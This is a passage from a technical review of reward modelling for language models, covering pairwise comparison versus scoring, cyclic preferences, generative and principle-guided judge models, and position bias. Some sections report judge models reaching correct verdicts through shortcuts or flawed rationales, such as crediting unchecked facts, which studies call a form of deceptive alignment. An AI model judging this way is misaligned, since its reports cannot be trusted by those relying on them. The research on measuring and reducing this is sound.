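Lee and colleagues calculate differences from rewards that already exist. Asking people to compare two answers directly is a separate choice, and it helps if their comparisons are less noisy than their ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

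| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
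| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so errors on those tasks were measured as disagreements between workers. Comparing items was faster and more accurate than scoring them in every task, but the advantage was smallest for taglines, which are probably the most similar to a chatbot's answers.

Comparisons can be less noisy than scores and still give worse estimates, because a comparison provides at most one bit of information and a score can provide more. Shah and colleagues proved that comparisons give better estimates if their noise is below a threshold. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), this threshold depends on the noise levels and the range of true qualities, but not on the number of items or labels. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known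 answers before choosing one.

Newer studies of images also found advantages to comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared images and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed more and worked faster when they compared. For text, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than a standard method in which annotators mark the errors in each one.

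The image ratings also show that annotators use the same scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. If the same lenient person rates every answer to a prompt, the leniency is a prompt-only offset, and differencing removes it. If different people rate the answers, their differences in leniency remain. Differencing also can't correct for people who use more of the scale than others, because their scores are further apart.

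Human comparisons of language-model answers are noisy, but the evidence doesn't clearly show whether ratings are worse. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Individuals are also inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested reward models only on the clear preferences.

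Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons but measured agreement differently for each, so their figures don't show which was more reliable. Their experiment also shows how hard it is to find a neutral test. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage.

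Even perfectly reliable comparisons don't show how much better the winning answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm that uses only which answer won can systematically find the model people like best. Suppose one model fixes a serious factual error on one prompt, and another slightly improves the style on a different prompt. Each change wins one comparison, but people may care far more about the factual error. Whitfill collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers, and found that adding such data to preference training improved results on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. Value difference regression doesn't have this limitation because it keeps the size of the gaps between rewards, although it discards their level.

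### Cyclic preferences

Value regression and value difference regression both produce one score per answer, so neither can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B), s(B) > s(C) and s(C) > s(A), but the first two inequalities give s(A) > s(C), which contradicts the third.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) uses the sum of the preference gaps around a loop to split preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose people prefer A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and A to C by only 1. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A are 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3. Dividing that sum equally among the three gaps gives a cyclic part of 1, 1 and 1, which leaves a linear part of 1, 1 and −2. Scores can still put A, B and C in the right order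 because the choices don't form a cycle, but they can't reproduce the sizes of all three gaps.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every person is consistent. If three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three labellers, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random from a common distribution, and a cycle somewhere among many answers may matter little in practice. Noise also produces apparent cycles. If three answers are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time.

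A model that reads both answers together can represent a cycle, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a *general preference model* that avoids both problems. It reads each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a score. With two-dimensional vectors v = (v₁, v₂) for answer A and w = (w₁, w₂) for answer B, the preference for A over B is

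s(A over B) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

and the sigmoid function turns this into a probability. Swapping the answers only changes the sign, so the order can't matter. If the vectors for A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next by 0.87, which means a 70% chance of winning. If the second number is the same positive constant for every answer, the formula reduces to a multiple of v₁ − w₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger vectors combine several such two-dimensional blocks and can represent any pattern of preferences.

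Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles, such as one in which instruction-following beats honesty, honesty beats truthfulness and truthfulness beats instruction-following. The model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in all four cycles, while a Bradley-Terry model correctly predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model such as Bradley-Terry must get at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. These results show that the model can learn cycles, but not that real preference data contain many.

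On RewardBench, the best general preference model scored 82.3 with a 2B base model, compared with 74.9 for Bradley-Terry. With an 8B base model, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. RewardBench has only one pair of answers per prompt, so its labels can't contain a cycle. The gains must therefore come from something other than handling cycles, perhaps the extra flexibility of the vectors.

The results for trained policies are weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a general preference model and with a Bradley-Terry model, then had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers with GPT-4-turbo's own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. After the last round of training, the general preference model led to a higher win rate in all four settings, for instance 41.5% against 38.6%. But its policies wrote longer answers, and once the benchmark corrected for length, Bradley-Terry was ahead in all four.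 *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) has since proposed a model that learns the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately.

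## Reward models that write out their judgement

The general preference model reads each answer on its own and compares the two afterwards. A pairwise generative reward model reads both answers together, writes a critique and ends with a verdict. It can check one answer against the other and write more about a hard comparison than an easy one.

### From two answers to a verdict

The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) is a typical example. A comparison has four steps:

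1. **Input.** A program puts the prompt and the two answers into a fixed template. The template tells the model to consider accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness, level of detail and how well each answer follows the instructions. It also tells the model to disregard the answers' order and length.
2. **Critique.** The model writes out its reasoning. Given two computer programs, it might work through each one on a few inputs, find a mistake and revise its first opinion.
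3. **Verdict.** The model ends with the label of the better answer in a fixed format. Ties are not allowed.
4. **Reading.** A second program finds the label and ignores the rest of the text.

The critique can influence the verdict because a language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including the text it wrote itself. The model takes exactly two answers, which leaves more room for reasoning.

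### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Preference datasets record which answer won but seldom contain written reasoning that a model could imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only the label. As with DeepSeek-GRM, GRPO compares several judgements of the same pair. Each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If six of eight judgements are right, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. The advantage applies to every word of a judgement, so training reinforces all the reasoning before a right verdict, sound or not.

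*Reward Reasoning Model* gives a wrong verdict a reward of −1 instead of 0. This makes no difference to the advantages, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge each way. The judge trained with −1 did worse on five of six test sets and better on the other, with gaps of 0.1 to 6.3 points. Since the two schemes should be nearly equivalent, much of the difference is probably chance, and similar gaps between other judges may be too.

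*Reward Reasoning Model* trained on about 420,000 preference pairs. Some came from existing datasets, some were labelled by GPT-4o, and another 180,000 paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, as checked by a program. The starting points were Qwen models that had already learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. As a control, the same models were trained on the same data to give a verdict immediately.

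| RewardBench category | 7B, verdict only | 7B, with reasoning | 32B, verdict only | 32B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Writing out the judgement helped a great deal with mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category. Results in the other categories were mixed, and the larger model's score on difficult chat fell by four points.

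A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, still had the highest RewardBench score, at 94.3. But the 32B reasoning model did better when picking the best of 32 answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It chose a correct answer 77.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the scalar model. The gap was largest in competition mathematics, where the reasoning model can solve the problem before judging the answers.

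*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a stage before reinforcement learning on verdicts, in which the model learns to imitate high-quality reasoning from other models. On RM-Bench, the 7B version built on a DeepSeek-distilled model scored 72.4 and the 32B version 83.9, compared with 70.1 for the scalar Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Almost three quarters of the 32B model's lead came from the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer. It scored 76.7 on these pairs and the scalar model 46.6, while on the easy pairs they scored 89.5 and 89.0. The 7B version was also far ahead of the scalar model on the hard pairs, with 68.1, but well behind it on the easy ones, with 75.9. The later 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did even better on the hard pairs with scalar scores, so reasoning is not the only way to improve on them.

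As a control, Chen, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same data without reasoning. It averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for the full method. Most of the difference came from RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where the control scored 65.9 and the full method 73.0. On RewardBench the difference was only half a point.

### GRAM and the link to the Bradley-Terry loss

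*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that reads both answers but writes no critique. It predicts a single token, A or B, and the probability of that token gives the strength of the preference. The main aim was to learn from data without preference labels, which is much easier to get.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns, without labels, to produce two different answers to each prompt, one after the other. This teaches it what answers look like and how they can differ. In the second, it learns from preference pairs to predict which answer is better.

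The second stage uses *label smoothing*, which stops a model from becoming too certain of its training labels. Let d be the model's raw score for token A minus its raw score for token B. The model then predicts A with probability σ(d) and B with probability σ(−d). If A is the labelled winner, ordinary training minimises −log σ(d). Label smoothing gives A a target probability of 1 − ε and B a target of ε:

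loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d)

Since log σ(−d) equals log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + ε · d

The first term has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss and the second penalises large gaps. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as d grows. With ε = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the loss is lowest when d is about 2.2 and the model predicts A with 90% probability. A generative judge trained this way therefore minimises a regularised version of the loss that scalar models use. Unlike a scalar model, which subtracts two separately calculated scores, GRAM calculates d from both answers together, so it can also represent cyclic preferences.

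Wang, Gan and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same 400,000 pairs. They trained GRAM on the pairs twice, first without the labels and then with them.

| Model | Test data like the training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Plain generative, 8B | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| GRAM, 8B | 70.4 | 85.1 |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Plain generative, 3B | 65.3 | 78.8 |
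| GRAM, 3B | 70.6 | 83.6 |

The scalar models did better than the plain generative ones on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. GRAM beat both kinds of model on both tests, although an 8B scalar model with an added text-prediction loss reached 72.7 on the familiar data. Label smoothing alone raised the plain 8B generative model's RewardBench score only from 80.0 to 80.7, so most of GRAM's gain must depend on the first stage.

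That stage also reduces the number of labels needed for a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy on summarisation, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000 pairs. In another test with 5,000 labelled pairs, a model without the first stage reached 56.5%. A first stage trained on data without summaries raised this to 67.4%, and one trained only on summaries raised it to 74.7%.

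### Scalar and generative models at different sizes

GRAM's advantage over scalar models at 8B doesn't carry over to judges that reason at length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on seven benchmarks, several of them about writing.

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar: Skywork-Reward (8B), INF-ORM (70B) | 68.7 | 71.8 |
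| Generative: *RM-R1* (7B, 32B) | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| Generative: *Reward Reasoning Model* (7B, 32B) | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen without reward training (7B, 32B) | 52.1 | 66.7 |

Scalar models led clearly at 7B to 8B, but generative models gained far more from extra size. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models scale better. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two scalar models come from different teams and were trained on different data. The generative models' gain also seems to come largely from the models they were trained from. Before any reward training, the distilled Qwen model scored 14.6 points higher at 32B than at 7B, a larger gain than either trained judge made. Skywork's Qwen3-based scalar models, which were all trained on the same data, did improve steadily from 0.6B to 8B. The comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues does show that a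 small model that reasons poorly makes a poor generative judge, even after reinforcement learning.

### Position bias

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which they appear can change its verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the better answer in 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 37.4% of pairs.

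Ordinary accuracy can hide position bias. If the better answer comes first half the time, a judge that always chooses the first answer scores 50%. *Position-consistent accuracy* counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. The judge that always chooses the first answer would score 0%, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge the pair in both orders and average the results, as GRAM does. Suppose the model should give an answer a 60% chance of winning but adds 15 percentage points for whichever answer comes first. Its two estimates are 75% and 45%, which average to 60%. This doubles the computation, and it removes the bias completely only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. If the model only names a winner and picks a different answer in each order, the result is a tie.

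The other remedies change the training. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B judge on 22,000 artificial pairs in three ways. Each pair appeared in one random order in the first version and in both orders in the second. The third version also used both orders, but gave the judge a reward of 1 only if it was right both times. The team tested the judges on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a larger set of answers that a program can check.

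| 8B judge | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, verdict changed | PPE, right in both orders | PPE, verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 36.6% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 42.0% | 27.7% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward for consistency | 45.4% | 26.0% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Swapped pairs alone made little difference on the larger set, while the consistency reward helped on both sets. The best 8B judge still changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed in more than a quarter of pairs, and a 70B judge trained on both orders did so in about a fifth. Judges that score each answer separately avoid this problem, though they can give both answers the same score.

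*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced position bias without rewarding the judge for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. The judge trains on labels it produces itself. For each pair, it writes eight judgements, scored −1 if they prefer the first answer and +1 if they prefer the second. A program adds the average of these scores to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight judgements prefer the first answer, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the new label favours the second answer. Judgements that match the new label earn 1 and the others earn −1. A matching judgement earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques in the group.

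A 4B model's average position-consistent accuracy on RewardBench and JudgeBench rose from 59.9 to 61.3 with ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels, and to 65.2 with ConsistRM. Liang and colleagues suspect that on hard pairs, ordinary training teaches shallow associations between prompts and verdicts instead of sound reasoning. ConsistRM also had a higher average over five benchmarks, 71.0 against 69.8 for training on human labels. Removing the memory of earlier labels from the 8B version lowered its score by about three points.

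Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times, so their description of the method as free of human annotation is not quite accurate. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judgement is correct, and a judge that repeats the same mistake every time will reinforce it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verdict has only two possible values, so a judge can easily be right by luck or by a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer. In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely leads to the correct solution, because there are so many possible wrong solutions. A reward based only on the verdict is therefore a much weaker signal of good reasoning than a reward for solving a mathematical problem correctly.

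Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the judge reached the right verdict with a wrong critique. It compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, rated both as factually correct, and chose the first for its better structure. A human annotator also chose the first answer, but because the second contained historical errors.

To measure how often this happens, the team used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. A language model extracted the main points from the human's and the judge's critiques and measured how much they overlapped. Among correct verdicts, the judge's critique failed this test in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for the 7B *RM-R1* model. On 49 examples the team had checked by hand, Gemini correctly distinguished sound critiques from flawed ones 92% of the time when it had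 a human critique for comparison, but only 73% of the time without one. The check is small, and the measure may count a valid criticism as flawed if the annotator didn't mention it.

The team then made the overlap part of the training reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right verdict earns 1, and a right verdict with a good critique earns a bonus. A wrong verdict never earns the bonus, because its critique is almost always flawed too. Few datasets include human critiques, so the team trained a second, scalar model on those that do and used it to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept updating this model during training as the judge's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

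The new reward raised the 7B judge's average over the seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4. The paper lists the new average as 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4. The 32B version scored 73.0, ahead of the 70B scalar model but behind GPT-5, which scored 74.6 without special training.

Supervised critiques helped more when the 7B judge was used to select answers or train a policy. Choosing among eight programs per coding task, the judge with supervised critiques raised the share of tasks solved from 77.1% to 86.0%, while the judge trained on verdicts alone lowered it to 75.0%. The team also trained a policy with each judge and had four AI models compare the policies' answers. On average, the models preferred the policy from the judge with supervised critiques in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4%. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its advantage.

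*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure, *rationale consistency*, which is the average share of the reasons in a human explanation that the judge also gives. GPT-5 split each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, and the judge listed up to five of its own. Another language model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one vague statement couldn't cover several specific ones.

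In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 noticed that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini matched none of them; it praised the emoji and gave the answer credit for a heading labelling it as under 100 characters, without checking the actual length. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure. The paper calls the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its goals, but a model could produce these results without any such intent.

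Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a right verdict with no valid reason gets no reward. The score also depends on the order of the reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The score is the sum of these divided by four, or 0.42. If the two matches came first, the score would be 0.5.

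This reward increased rationale consistency to 0.37, but on unfamiliar creative-writing data consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it raised a 30B judge's accuracy from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

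*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also changes what the judge writes. The judge first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers and gives a verdict.

A larger language model wrote the training examples in separate steps. When it wrote the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that justified a choice it had already made. The judge first learned from 50,000 of these examples. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The reward is again a product, here of the verdict's correctness and the share of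 reference evidence that the judge found. It counts at most as many of the judge's claims as there are pieces of reference evidence. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the 8B judge on pairs from HelpSteer3. They counted a correct verdict as *spurious* if the judge reached it without the relevant evidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Evidence found | Spurious correct verdicts |
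|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on verdicts | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised accuracy by 0.6 points but doubled the share of spurious verdicts. It also lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.5 to 71.8, while the full reward raised it to 76.1. These figures support the finding of the two earlier studies, but a language model wrote the reference evidence here, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model. The 8B judge averaged 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, ahead of GPT-4o's 79.6. On RewardBench alone, the scalar ArmoRM scored higher than the judge, with 90.4 against 86.1. The comparison leaves out the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

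## Principles and rubrics that guide the judgement

A judge that chooses its own reasons for a verdict can base it on emoji, as o3-mini did with the advertisements. Several teams therefore make the judge work from stated criteria. A *principle* is a single criterion in words, such as "an explanation should use vivid analogies". A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with weights, against which a judge checks or scores an answer. Criteria also make it easier to score answers separately, because the judge can check each answer against the list instead of comparing it with another answer. The main design choice is who writes the criteria: the judge after reading the answers, the user, or a model that reads only the task.

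### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues let the judge write its own principles. DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt and any number of answers together, then writes a judgement in three parts:

1. **Principles.** The template supplies four general criteria: how well an answer follows the instructions, its usefulness, its level of detail and its relevance. The model adds criteria that suit the request and gives each a weight.
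2. **Critiques.** The model assesses each answer against the criteria.
3. **Scores.** The model gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program reads from the text.

In one test case, a user wanted a review of a behavioural neuroscience course with analogies and metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM weighted the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, in line with the label, while a scalar model scored the first answer higher. The weights only guide what DeepSeek-GRM writes. It writes the final score itself, and no program calculates a weighted sum.

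Before training, the team tested whether principles help. For each test item, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and the team kept the principles that led to scores matching the label. On the difficult chat pairs of RewardBench, these filtered principles raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-27B from 59.1 to 68.0, while unfiltered principles that Gemma wrote itself raised it only to 64.0. GPT-4o gained 1.7 points from the filtered principles and nothing from its own unfiltered ones. On pairs that test precise instructions, filtered principles added one to two points, and unfiltered self-written ones slightly lowered both models' accuracy.

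The team measured accuracy on the same items whose labels the filter had used. The filtered figures therefore indicate how much good principles could improve accuracy, but a model judging without labels may not achieve that gain.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Self-Principled Critique Tuning is the two-stage method with which Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B to write useful principles and critiques.

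In the first stage, the model learned to imitate selected judgements. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each set of answers. The team rejected every judgement that didn't give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped sets where all three judgements were right, because these were too easy to teach the model much.

On some sets the earlier model rarely found the best answer, so the team also used *hinted sampling*, in which the prompt reveals which answer is best. In some hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, the model took shortcuts instead of evaluating the answers fully. Both kinds of judgement were still useful. After the first stage alone, the model averaged 68.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 68.0 without the hinted judgements and 67.4 without the unhinted ones.

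The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 237,000 examples. The judge gets the +1 reward described in the first section only if it scores the best answer strictly higher than every other, so a tie for first place gets −1. The team used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model instead of a separate reward for correct formatting, because with a weak penalty the judge's accuracy collapsed on some benchmark categories, such as chat.

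DeepSeek-GRM gives pointwise scores, but its training signal for several answers is comparative. If A is the best of answers A, B and C, the model earns +1 whether it scores them 9, 8 and 2, or 3, 2 and 1, or 10, 1 and 9. The reward doesn't teach the model how to rank the other answers or how high any score should be. Single answers have a pointwise label, but it is only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the template for those examples also asks for a 0 or 1. In reinforcement learning, the model therefore has only the template's description of the levels to indicate what a 7 out of 10 means, because no label does.

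The scores still carry some absolute information. The ReaLMistake benchmark has one answer per prompt, and the judge has to recognise which answers contain errors. The metric is the probability that an error-free answer scores higher than a faulty answer to a different prompt, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2%, against 69.3% for a scalar model trained on comparable data and 65.8% for the standard chat version of Gemma.

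### Voting and the meta reward model

DeepSeek-GRM can write several judgements of the same answers, each with its own principles. A program shuffles the answers before each judgement, to counter position bias, and adds up the scores. Suppose four judgements of two answers give (7, 7), (8, 6), (6, 7) and (8, 7). The first judgement is a tie and the third favours the second answer, but the first answer wins by 29 to 27. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since the total of four judgements can range from 4 to 40.

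A plain sum gives bad judgements the same weight as good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a *meta reward model*, a scalar model that takes the prompt, the answers and a complete judgement and predicts whether the judgement is correct. By default, the program sums only the half of the judgements with the highest predictions. If it keeps the second and fourth judgements in the example, the totals become 16 and 13, and the lead grows from two points to three.

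A coding case from the tests shows the same process with real scores. Two JavaScript programs were meant to compute a number sequence, but only one did so correctly. One judgement wrongly reported a mistake in both and gave each an 8. The other two favoured the correct program, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so its total across all three judgements was 27, against 20 for the other program. The meta model rated the tied judgement −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7, so a filter would have removed the tied one first.

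The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with two other 27B models that the team trained on the same data where possible. PPE Preference contains human preferences between chat answers, while PPE Correctness contains answers that can be checked.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
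| Generative, pairwise verdict | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The single judgement here comes from greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The 67.9 in the first section came from random sampling, which is less accurate for one judgement but necessary for voting. Compared with the greedy result, 32 votes add only 1.1 points, and the meta model adds another 1.8.

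Principles made voting more effective. With eight votes, the full model averaged 70.6. The version without principles averaged 68.0, only half a point more than it scored with a single greedy judgement. The pairwise judge also gained little from eight votes, rising from 67.0 to 67.6. Each of its samples yields only a winner, so the vote count doesn't reflect how clear each win was.

The scalar model was clearly better on checkable tasks, scoring 66.7 against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8. On pairs of programs, the scalar model scored 68.8 and DeepSeek-GRM 50.1, no better than guessing. When DeepSeek-GRM also received the correct solution, its accuracy on checkable tasks rose to 91.6, so its main difficulty is working out the right answer. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, however, the scalar model chose the less harmful answer only 51.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for DeepSeek-GRM.

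The scalar model's RewardBench score may also be too low. The paper lists 81.7, but the model's four category scores average 87.1. Another scalar baseline has exactly the reverse discrepancy, so the two scores were probably swapped. With 87.1, the scalar model's overall average would be 70.0, the same as DeepSeek-GRM's with a single judgement.

Liu and colleagues also argue that taking more votes from a model can work as well as using a larger one. On RewardBench, the 27B model with 32 votes scored 88.5, and a 671B version with one judgement scored 88.4. But the larger model went through only the first training stage, with 50,000 selected judgements, so the comparison favours the smaller one.

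The principles are also useful to other judges. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat rose from 76.1 to 78.1 when it used principles from DeepSeek-GRM, slightly more than when it used its own filtered principles. In a sample of errors the team examined, most of the principles were sensible and the mistakes were in the critiques, usually because the model lacked expertise or couldn't count or match patterns reliably. In one conversation about cryptocurrencies, the user complained that the listed prices were out of date, and the judge credited one answer with accurate live prices even though the judge couldn't check them.

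DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles after reading the answers, so the criteria applied to an answer may depend on which other answers are in the group. This had little effect on average accuracy. The model identified the best of several helpful answers 62.3% of the time when it read them all at once and 62.1% when it compared the best answer with each of the others in turn. Even so, scores from different groups of answers may not be comparable.

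### Principles supplied by the user

The right criteria can also depend on the application. A customer service chatbot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, and the prompt and answers may not show which is wanted. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an 8B reward model that takes as input a principle stating the criteria, along with the prompt and a list of answers. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them all. Changing the principle changes the reward without new preference data or retraining.

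The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. Four large language models scored and ranked the answers for each principle. A program then looked for the longest part of one model's ranking in which at least three of the four models agreed on the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

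The training reward combines pointwise and comparative signals. It gives partial credit for scores close to the reference scores, compares the overall distributions of the two sets of scores, and measures how well the rankings agree. The penalty for misordering two answers grows with the gap between their reference scores. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. A further 15% of the reward depends on format, including whether the scores and the ranking agree. On the team's own benchmark, the full method reached 81.9% accuracy. Breaking the lists into pairs for training reduced this to 73.2%, and rewarding only exact matches reduced it to 78.2%.

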